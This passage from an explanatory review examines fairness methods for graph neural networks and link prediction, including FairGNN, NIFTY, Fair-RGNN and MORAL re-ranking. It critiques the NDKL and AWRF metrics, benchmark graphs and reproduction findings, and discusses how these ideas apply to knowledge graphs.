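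The same thing can happen on other graphs. Qian and colleagues trained FairGNN to predict whether basketball players earn more than the median salary. Selecting the version with the highest AUC yielded a model that gave nobody the positive label, so it had an accuracy of 47.9%, an F1 of zero and no gap on either fairness measure. AUC measures how well a model ranks people, so it can be high even if every score falls on the same side of the cut-off.

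Researchers can also make one method look better by using different rules to select each method's models. According to Qian and colleagues, the original NIFTY experiments used the lowest validation error to select NIFTY models and the highest AUC to select FairGNN models. Researchers could make such comparisons easier to judge by using one rule for every method and reporting the accuracy of always predicting the most common label.

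### What did the benchmark leave out?

All links in Sasaki's graphs have the same type, so a graph neural network can't distinguish a link to Eva's mother from a link to her sister. This makes the graphs suitable for methods designed for social networks, but it removes one of the main differences between a social network and a knowledge graph. The benchmark therefore tests these methods on data from knowledge graphs without the link types that knowledge graphs usually have.

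The labels and groups are also broad. A professor and a head of government share one label in YAGO, and someone who has been both an actor and a politician has no obvious label. "Non-Western" combines people from most countries, so a model could work well for Japanese people and badly for Nigerians, and the gap would not show it. Sasaki acknowledges the limits of using yes-or-no labels and only two groups, and plans to add other fairness measures.

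Missing facts are also a problem. Only 8% of the people in the Wikidata graph have both a known gender and a usable label. A test can only score predictions for people whose right answer is known, so it can't show how well a model would do for someone like Eva.

### What happens if the network keeps relation types?

*Fair-RGNN* (Chuang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for networks that do distinguish relations. It works with R-GCN and with CompGCN, which learns vectors for relations as well as entities. The detailed results below come from the study's 2022 preprint.

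The method targets paths such as engineer → person → male. It measures how strongly an occupation is associated with a gender by multiplying four vectors position by position: those for the occupation, the relation *occupation*, the relation *gender* and the gender. In the family example, engineer is at (1, 0.5), male at (1, 0) and female at (−1, 0). If both relation vectors are (1, 1), the product is (1, 0) for male and (−1, 0) for female.

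Training then has three goals:

1. Predict the facts in the graph accurately.
2. Make the two products as similar as possible. Here the distance between them is 2.
3. Keep the vectors for male and female apart. Otherwise, the program could meet the second goal by making them identical.

Moving engineer to (0, 0.5) would achieve the second and third goals, because both products would then be (0, 0). Subtracting a gender direction gives the same result, but this method moves engineer during training, while the network is still learning from neighbouring nodes.

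The preprint also uses an *inclination score*, which compares the lengths of the two products instead of the distance between them. In this example both lengths are 1, so the score is zero and doesn't reflect engineer's strong lean towards male, although the training penalty does.

Chuang and colleagues tested predictions of people's occupations on FB15K-237, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and predictions of basketball players' salaries, with nationality (US or non-US) as the sensitive attribute. They averaged the gaps over all occupations or salary bands. The table shows each result before and after debiasing.

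| Data and network | Mean reciprocal rank | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, R-GCN | 0.170 → 0.171 | 0.141 → 0.050 | 0.249 → 0.136 |
| Occupation, CompGCN | 0.222 → 0.224 | 0.051 → 0.036 | 0.063 → 0.031 |
| Salary, R-GCN | 0.247 → 0.244 | 0.157 → 0.033 | 0.404 → 0.122 |
| Salary, CompGCN | 0.349 → 0.346 | 0.250 → 0.126 | 0.258 → 0.229 |

All the gaps shrank with almost no change in overall accuracy, a better result than any method achieved in Sasaki's benchmark. But mean reciprocal rank again covers the whole graph, so accuracy on occupations could have fallen without much effect on it. The preprint also gives two values for CompGCN's starting ΔSP for occupation, 0.0513 in the main results and 0.0013 in a second table. The second is probably a misprint, but if it is correct, the method made that gap larger.

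Simpler models sometimes had smaller gaps without any debiasing. PairRE, an ordinary embedding model, had a ΔSP of 0.015 and a ΔEO of 0.006 on occupations, both lower than either debiased network's. Its mean reciprocal rank of 0.186 was above R-GCN's and below CompGCN's. Either PairRE is fairer, or it predicts so few people's occupations correctly that the gap can only be small. Measuring recall separately for men and women would distinguish between these explanations.

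Chuang and colleagues argue that gender bias grows as a network uses longer paths. Their evidence is that R-GCN had larger gaps with two or three rounds of combining information from neighbours than with one. But going from two rounds to three reduced three of the four gaps they measured on FB15K-237. The first step beyond immediate neighbours may therefore affect bias more than further rounds do.

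Only FB15K-237 began as a knowledge graph. The researchers made the basketball graph from a table by turning each column into a relation. That graph may cover about 400 players, as a similar dataset does. A fifth of them, divided among six salary bands, would be about 13 players per band, and only some of those would be from outside the US. A few different predictions could therefore change the salary results considerably.

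### Do these methods work better on other graphs?

*A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten methods on seven graphs, none of them a knowledge graph. Its results are more encouraging than Sasaki's. NIFTY had a smaller ΔSP than the plain network on all seven graphs, and so did FairGNN on the six where it ran. On Pokec-n, NIFTY reduced ΔSP from 14.7 to 2.4 points and FairGNN reduced it to 8.1, while AUC changed by less than two points.

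The type of graph can't be the main reason for this difference, because the benchmarks give conflicting results even on graphs they share. In Sasaki's GCN results, NIFTY had a larger ΔSP than the plain network on eight of nine graphs, including Credit, Bail and every Pokec sample, though some of the differences were tiny.

Measured bias varies between studies even for a plain network with no fairness method. On the full Pokec-n graph, Dong and colleagues reported a ΔSP of 14.7 points for such a network, Qian and colleagues reported 7.8, and Sasaki reported 2.6. These differences are as large as many of the improvements credited to fairness methods. They probably arise partly because each team defined the labels differently, since the AUC for the same graph ranged from 67 to 95.

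FairWalk and CrossWalk had the smallest ΔSP on most of Dong and colleagues' graphs. Both methods follow random paths through the graph, steering them towards people in other groups, and learn vectors from the paths without using people's features. Ignoring features may be why they are fairer, but they are usually less accurate. Sasaki didn't test either method, so it isn't known how they would do on graphs with as few links as Sasaki's.

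### Are the usual test graphs really graphs?

Researchers made three of the most common test graphs, German Credit, Bail and Credit, by linking similar people in tables. These links add little information beyond the features, so a graph neural network gains little from them.

Qian and colleagues compared graph neural networks with an ordinary neural network that ignores the links. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then ΔSP.

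| | German Credit | Bail | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores links | 71.4, 7.3 | 88.1, 0.8 | 76.9, 2.3 |
| Plain GCN | 71.5, 36.7 | 84.5, 7.4 | 73.6, 11.5 |
| FairGNN | 69.8, 1.8 | 84.5, 7.3 | 73.4, 4.4 |
| NIFTY | 70.4, 4.8 | 77.7, 5.0 | 73.5, 8.6 |

On Bail, the network without links was more accurate and assigned labels more equally. Ignoring the links is the best way to reduce the gap on that dataset. On German Credit, both fairness methods had smaller gaps than the network without links, although Qian and colleagues write that this network did better on every measure.

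The result for Credit is less convincing. The simple network's ΔSP averaged 2.26 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 4.51. Because a gap can't be negative, the standard deviation of five values can be twice their mean only if four of them are zero, so four runs must have had no measurable gap. The ΔEO results follow the same pattern. In those four runs, the network most likely gave everyone the same label, which would be 77.9% accurate. The average accuracy also fits four runs at 77.9% and one at 73%. The simple network therefore looks both fairer and more accurate on Credit because it usually didn't distinguish between customers.

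To provide better tests, Qian and colleagues built new graphs in which links improve accuracy. One contains athletes on Twitter, with the sport as the label and race as the sensitive attribute. Adding the links raised accuracy from 67% to 95% and ΔSP from 30 to 81 points. A perfectly accurate model would have a ΔSP of about 86, because most of the Black athletes in the data play basketball and most of the white ones play baseball, but Qian and colleagues count the increase as a loss of fairness. ΔEO fell from 9.0 to 3.5 points, so by that measure the links made the predictions fairer.

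Researchers continue to use the converted tables. *FairGE* (2026) lists Bail and Credit among its "real-world social network datasets", and *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) converts tables by linking each person to the ten most similar people. *FairPGT* (November 2026) also uses the Credit graph. For two graphs with no demographic attribute, it groups people by the similarity of their features. These groups may not correspond to gender, nationality or any other social category, so a smaller gap between them is not evidence that a method would treat real social groups more fairly.

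## What does fairness mean for ranked links, and can re-ranking deliver it?

Social networks that suggest friends and programs that suggest missing facts to editors both show ranked lists. Most people read only the top, so fairness depends on which links appear there. Re-ranking works much as it does for recommended products, and it can reliably give a list a chosen mix of links. In the most careful recent test, it barely reduced accuracy, but the lists in that test had little bias to remove and none came from a knowledge graph.

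### Comparing links within and between groups

The older approach, *dyadic fairness*, sorts links into two kinds. Within-group links join people who share the sensitive attribute, and between-group links join people who don't. Its usual measure is

ΔDP = |average score of within-group links − average score of between-group links|

A score here is the model's estimated probability that the link exists. Instead of comparing scores, some researchers compare the share of each kind of link that the model selects. The aim is to stop a model from exaggerating homophily by recommending mostly men to men and women to women. Researchers still build on this approach, as in *FairProp* (October 2026).

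Two methods from this tradition serve as standard comparisons. FairAdj alternates between training a link predictor and adjusting the weights of the graph's existing links to bring the two averages closer together. *Obtaining Dyadic Fairness by Optimal Transport* (2022) notes that FairAdj also limits how far the graph's structure can change, to protect accuracy. At each step of a random path, FairWalk picks a group at random, then a neighbour from that group. If a woman has nine female friends and one male friend, an ordinary random path moves from her to the man 10% of the time, compared with 50% for FairWalk.

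### What the older measure misses

The objection from Mattos and colleagues that averages over pairs can hide gaps between subgroups also applies to ranked lists. Suppose a model's top ten friend suggestions are in this order:

mixed, male–male, female–female, mixed, male–male, female–female, mixed, male–male, female–female, mixed

The list has three male–male links, three female–female links and four mixed ones. If the within-group links have an average score of 0.90 and the mixed links 0.88, ΔDP is 0.02. Replacing each female–female link with a male–male link that has the same score removes all links between women from the list, but the within-group average and ΔDP don't change. Counting the selected links doesn't reveal the loss either, because six of the ten are within-group before and after.

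ΔDP also ignores order. Moving all four mixed links to the bottom of the list would leave it at 0.02.

In *k-hop Fairness*, Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026) also object that a model can add between-group links most easily where the groups already mix, which does nothing for people in segregated parts of the network. They therefore compare groups separately at each distance, for example among friends of friends. On several social and citation networks, they reduced the gaps at chosen distances by adjusting scores after training. At distance one, this did not reduce accuracy, but the adjusted pairs were already linked, so nobody would have received a new suggestion. At distance two, where most useful suggestions lie, accuracy could fall substantially.

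### NDKL: checking the mix at every rank

Mattos and colleagues propose judging a list by its mix of link types. They use normalised discounted KL divergence, or NDKL, which Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, developed for ranking job candidates at LinkedIn:

NDKL = (1/Z) × sum over ranks k of D(mix of the top k, target mix) / log₂(k + 1)

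D is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two mixes match. Dividing by log₂(k + 1) gives early ranks more weight, and Z is the sum of those weights. Mattos and colleagues take the target from the existing graph.

Suppose 30% of the graph's links are male–male, 30% female–female and 40% mixed. In the original top ten, the mix at rank 10 matches the target exactly, so that term is zero. After the replacement, the mix is 60%, 0% and 40%. The divergence is

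0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0 + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.4) ≈ 0.42

The weight at rank 10 is 1/log₂(11) ≈ 0.29, so the term is about 0.12. Adding all ten terms and dividing by Z = 4.54 gives an NDKL of 0.26 for the original list and 0.53 for the altered one.

The original list scores above zero because a single link can't match a target spread across three types. Its first link is of the mixed type, which alone gives a divergence of ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92. Mattos and colleagues give zero as the lower bound, but no real list can reach it. The lowest possible score depends on the target and the length of the list.

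Geyik and colleagues point out that NDKL doesn't show which group is disadvantaged. In this example, if the male–male and female–female links had traded places in the original order, replacing the male–male links with female–female ones would also give 0.53.

### Attention-weighted rank fairness

Attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF) makes one comparison for the whole list. It adds up the attention each link type receives, converts the totals to shares and measures their distance from the target. With the same weights as NDKL, mixed links receive 45% of the attention in the original top ten, male–male links 29% and female–female links 25%. The absolute differences from the target add up to about 0.10 before the replacement and 0.60 after it.

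Whether a ranking meets a fairness target depends on how people read it. Suppose the target is 30% female–female links, and the only such link in a list of ten is at the top. These links make up 100% of what someone sees if they read only the first suggestion, but 10% if they read all ten. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) showed that the same ranking can look biased for or against a group depending on the assumed pattern of attention.

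Published AWRF scores also differ in whether 0 or 1 means fair. In the example above, 0 is fair. The *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023), which describes a competition to rank Wikipedia articles fairly, subtracts the distance from 1, so 1 is fair. It also uses a different distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can give unfair rankings high scores. A calculation in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) implies that if the target is to split attention 90% to 10% between two groups, a list that gives the smaller group almost no attention still scores about 0.95.

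### How MORAL builds a list

MORAL is the re-ranking method of Mattos and colleagues. For two genders, it works like this:

1. Train three link predictors, one on male–male links, one on female–female links and one on mixed links.
2. Use each predictor to sort the candidate links of its own type.
3. For the next place in the final list, consider the best remaining link of each type. Calculate what the list's mix would be with each one added.
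4. Add the link that brings the mix closest to the target by KL divergence.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is full.

With the target of 30%, 30% and 40%, MORAL starts with a mixed link, because that gives the smallest divergence. For the second link, male–male and female–female are equally good, so the program takes whichever type comes first in its code. If that is male–male, a female–female link follows, and MORAL reproduces the order of the original top ten.

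The separate predictors address a weakness of graph neural networks, which can give a man and a woman the same vector if their surroundings in the graph look alike. The network then can't distinguish a mixed-gender link from a same-gender one.

MORAL compares scores only within a link type, because scores from separately trained models may not be comparable. But it would put a female–female link third even if its estimated probability were 0.2 and the next male–male link's were 0.99. It also counts types of link rather than people, so the same woman could appear in all three female–female links.

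### What did the reproduction find?

In August 2026, Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, repeated the main experiments. They found several errors and omissions in the released code:

- It calculated the target from the groups of people instead of from the types of link.
- It calculated ΔDP from the group of only one person in each pair.
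- MORAL's merging step used raw counts where the formula needs proportions.
- The code for NDKL and for splitting the data was missing. The NDKL code that the original team later supplied didn't fully match the published formula.
- The sensitive attribute in the two Pokec samples was gender in some places and region in others.

The last point may explain a large discrepancy in the reported share of mixed links. Mattos and colleagues list 5% for both Pokec samples, which is plausible for region, since friends often live near each other. The new study uses gender and lists 54% for Pokec-n. For Pokec-z, it lists 5% in one table, but its homophily figure implies 55%.

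The next table shows the corrected results for the top 1,000 links. Each cell gives NDKL, then precision in percent. DetConstSort is an older re-ranker from Geyik and colleagues.

| Method | Credit | Facebook | German | NBA | Pokec-n | Pokec-z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairAdj | out of memory | 0.02, 94 | 0.01, 99 | 0.04, 52 | out of memory | out of memory |
| FairWalk | 0.02, 100 | 0.02, 92 | 0.03, 85 | 0.03, 53 | 0.03, 100 | 0.03, 100 |
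| DetConstSort | 0.02, 100 | 0.02, 97 | 0.02, 95 | 0.01, 75 | 0.02, 100 | 0.03, 100 |
| MORAL | 0.00, 100 | 0.01, 97 | 0.01, 95 | 0.01, 75 | 0.01, 100 | 0.01, 100 |

In the reproduction, MORAL had the lowest NDKL or tied for it on every graph. But its advantage over DetConstSort was at most about 0.02, and the two methods had the same precision after rounding. The original paper reported precision of 0% to 7% for DetConstSort on four of the six graphs, which made MORAL look far better. The reproduction tested only three of the original nine competitors.

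Precision doesn't distinguish the methods on Credit and the two Pokec samples, because every method that ran scored 100%. These are the largest graphs, so the top 1,000 contains only the easiest of many thousands of test links. If the test used one false link for every true one, as AuditLP did, it was also much easier than real use, because Pokec-n has about 6,100 pairs of people for every friendship.

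### How much bias was there to remove?

Oldenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of re-ranking by keeping the three predictors and comparing their lists before and after MORAL's merging step. Average NDKL fell by 66.9%, from 0.0197 to 0.0065, and average AWRF fell by 92.6%. These averages cover eight graphs: the original six, a network of airline routes and a network of Wikipedia pages. On the original six alone, average NDKL fell by 65%.

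Before re-ranking, the scores were already close to what a random order of the candidate links would produce. Even in random order, the first few links would miss the target by chance. With three reasonably common link types, the divergence at rank k averages roughly 1/k, which gives an NDKL of about 0.02 over 1,000 ranks. The NDKL before re-ranking was 0.0215 on Pokec-n and 0.0213 on Pokec-z. The AWRF on Pokec-n was also close to chance, at 0.032 for the predictors' list and about 0.036 for random order. Re-ranking therefore mostly evened out chance variation, and the experiment shows little sign that the predictors favoured any link type.

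The test's design may be the reason. Oldenburg and colleagues chose false links with the same mix of types as the true ones, so any ranking that ignored type would come close to the target. In real use, a model scores every possible pair, and the mix of types among those pairs can be quite different.

MORAL's own NDKL was also predictable, because the merging step ignores scores when it chooses a type. Unless one type runs out, the target alone determines the sequence of types, which is why MORAL's NDKL had a standard deviation of 0.0000 on all eight graphs. On Facebook, where the most common type makes up 44% of links, the first link alone contributes about 0.0067 of the total of 0.0084. A low NDKL therefore shows that the program works as designed. The loss in accuracy matters more, but this test was too easy to measure it fully.

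The comparison with DetConstSort has a different problem. If that method works correctly, every link type is less than one link short of its target count at every rank. For three types and 1,000 ranks, this keeps AWRF below about 0.033, but the study reports 0.12 for both Pokec samples, which is worse than with no re-ranking. The re-ranker may have had the wrong target, run out of some type of link, or contained an error. Oldenburg and colleagues adapted it from the code for *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021), which ranks people, not links.

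### Does it work with more homophily or more groups?

Oldenburg and colleagues also generated artificial graphs of 1,000 people, varying the minority's size and each group's preference for its own members (homophily). MORAL's NDKL and AWRF were highest when about 60% of links were within groups. Precision tended to fall as homophily rose, and they attribute this to the predictors for rare link types having too few examples.

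They attribute the 60% peak to competition among link types for places in the ranking. A simpler explanation is that NDKL can't go as low when the target mix is more even. If three types were equally common, 67% of links would be within groups, and the first link would have a divergence of ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If one type made up 90% of links, putting a link of that type first would give a divergence of only 0.1.

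To test more than two groups, they divided the people in a version of Credit by age into up to ten groups, which gives up to 55 types of link. Precision stayed between 97% and 100%. ΔDP hardly changed, while NDKL and AWRF rose steadily with the number of groups. Part of this rise is again arithmetic, because with 55 equally common types the first link has a divergence of ln 55 ≈ 4.0. MORAL also needs a separate predictor for each type, which is a practical drawback.

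### A re-ranker in real use

The best evidence that re-ranking works outside the laboratory comes from LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, where Geyik and colleagues used a simple method called DetGreedy. It sets a minimum and maximum number of candidates from each group down to each rank. If women should make up 30% of a list, for example, at least three must be in the top ten. When a group is about to fall below its minimum, DetGreedy adds that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise it adds the best remaining candidate from any group that hasn't reached its maximum.

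DetGreedy can break these minimums when there are four or more groups, but DetConstSort provably never does. It adds a candidate whenever a group needs one to meet its minimum, then moves higher-scoring candidates up wherever this wouldn't push another candidate too low to meet its group's minimum.

In 2018, LinkedIn showed re-ranked search results to a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters for three weeks. The target for each search was the gender mix of the people who met the recruiter's criteria. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100, the less represented gender typically had about 77% of its target share without re-ranking and 99% with it. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and that candidates accepted didn't change significantly.

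Unlike any of the link prediction studies, this was a large randomised experiment with real users. But it tested rankings of people rather than links, and the published results don't show whether women received more messages or jobs.

### Where should the target come from?

A target copied from the graph stops a model from making a skew worse, but also preserves it. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the aim as avoiding amplification rather than correcting past bias. If few links in a network join two women because men once excluded them, MORAL will suggest such links just as rarely and still score very well on NDKL.

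Not every uneven mix reflects exclusion. On Facebook, 42% of links are mixed, and random links between the same people would be mixed 45% of the time. Most of the unevenness there comes from one gender being more numerous. In the German credit data, only 20% of links are mixed, against 43% for random links, so copying the graph would preserve a strong separation. (That graph is a converted table, so its links aren't social ties.)

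Both re-rankers can use any target. LinkedIn uses the mix among qualified candidates, which corresponds roughly to equal opportunity. Using the mix among all candidates would correspond to demographic parity. Whether to correct a historical skew is a question of values, as it is when someone edits a graph.

### Does the shape of the network matter?

*TopoFair* tested how much fairness depends on a network's structure. The study generated over 1,000 artificial graphs for each of three settings (political blogs, friendships and scientific co-authorship), then tried to predict each model's fairness from the graph's structure alone.

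Network structure explained between 74% and 97% of the variation in fairness for three ordinary link predictors. In blog and co-authorship networks, homophily alone accounted for 43% to 87% of that explained variation. In friendship networks its share was only 4% to 24%, and other features mattered more, such as how mixed people's immediate circles were.

The results of methods designed for fairness also depended on graph structure. Among friendship graphs with similar homophily, statistical parity was 52% to 54% worse for FairWalk and about 51% worse for FairAdj when information could spread less equally among the groups. A fair result on one network is therefore weak evidence that a method will be fair on another, even if the two have similar homophily.

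These figures use the within-group and between-group comparison, so they have the same limitations. *TopoFair* also didn't test MORAL or DetConstSort. Artificial graphs let researchers vary one feature at a time, but real networks may combine features in ways the generator never produces.

### What would change on a knowledge graph?

None of the six graphs used to test MORAL is a knowledge graph. Four are social networks, and the other two, Credit and German, are tables converted into graphs. In all six, links have no direction and are all of one kind.

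With two genders, taking direction into account gives four link types instead of three. For a relation such as "influenced by", a man influenced by a woman is a different fact from a woman influenced by a man. Suppose the target is 30% male–male, 30% female–female and 20% for each mixed direction. If the predictions match these shares except that every mixed link has a man influencing a woman, the three-type divergence is still zero, but the four-type divergence is 0.4 × ln 2 ≈ 0.28. Marey and colleagues' exposure measure distinguishes directions, and they show how to extend it to directed graphs.

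Each relation needs its own target. Most recorded marriages are mixed, while most links between teammates aren't, so a shared target could hide a skew in each. But dividing the links by relation as well as direction leaves few examples per predictor. In the family of six, three family relations and four directions make 12 combinations. The five family links fall into only four of these, so eight predictors would have no examples to learn from.

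**Many facts link a person to something without a gender.** MORAL's link types don't fit a fact such as (Eva, occupation, engineer), and FairLink has the same problem. LinkedIn's method would suit a recruiter's query, (?, occupation, engineer), because the query produces a list of people, but the target would need to be chosen carefully. The family graph records two male engineers and one female, so a target copied from it would give women a third of the places. Two of the five engineers are actually women, so a target based on the true share would give them 40%.

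About 80% of the people in Kronk's Wikidata data have a recorded gender. If the gaps were independent, both people in a pair would have a recorded gender in only about 64% of pairs. The TREC competition's version of AWRF leaves out items whose group is entirely unknown. A fairness score for Wikidata that did the same could overlook many of the least documented people.

Predicted facts need checking, so re-ranked predictions should go to editors rather than straight into the graph, as should links chosen by a method like FairGuide. A target mix could then ensure that women's missing occupations get a fair share of the editors' time.
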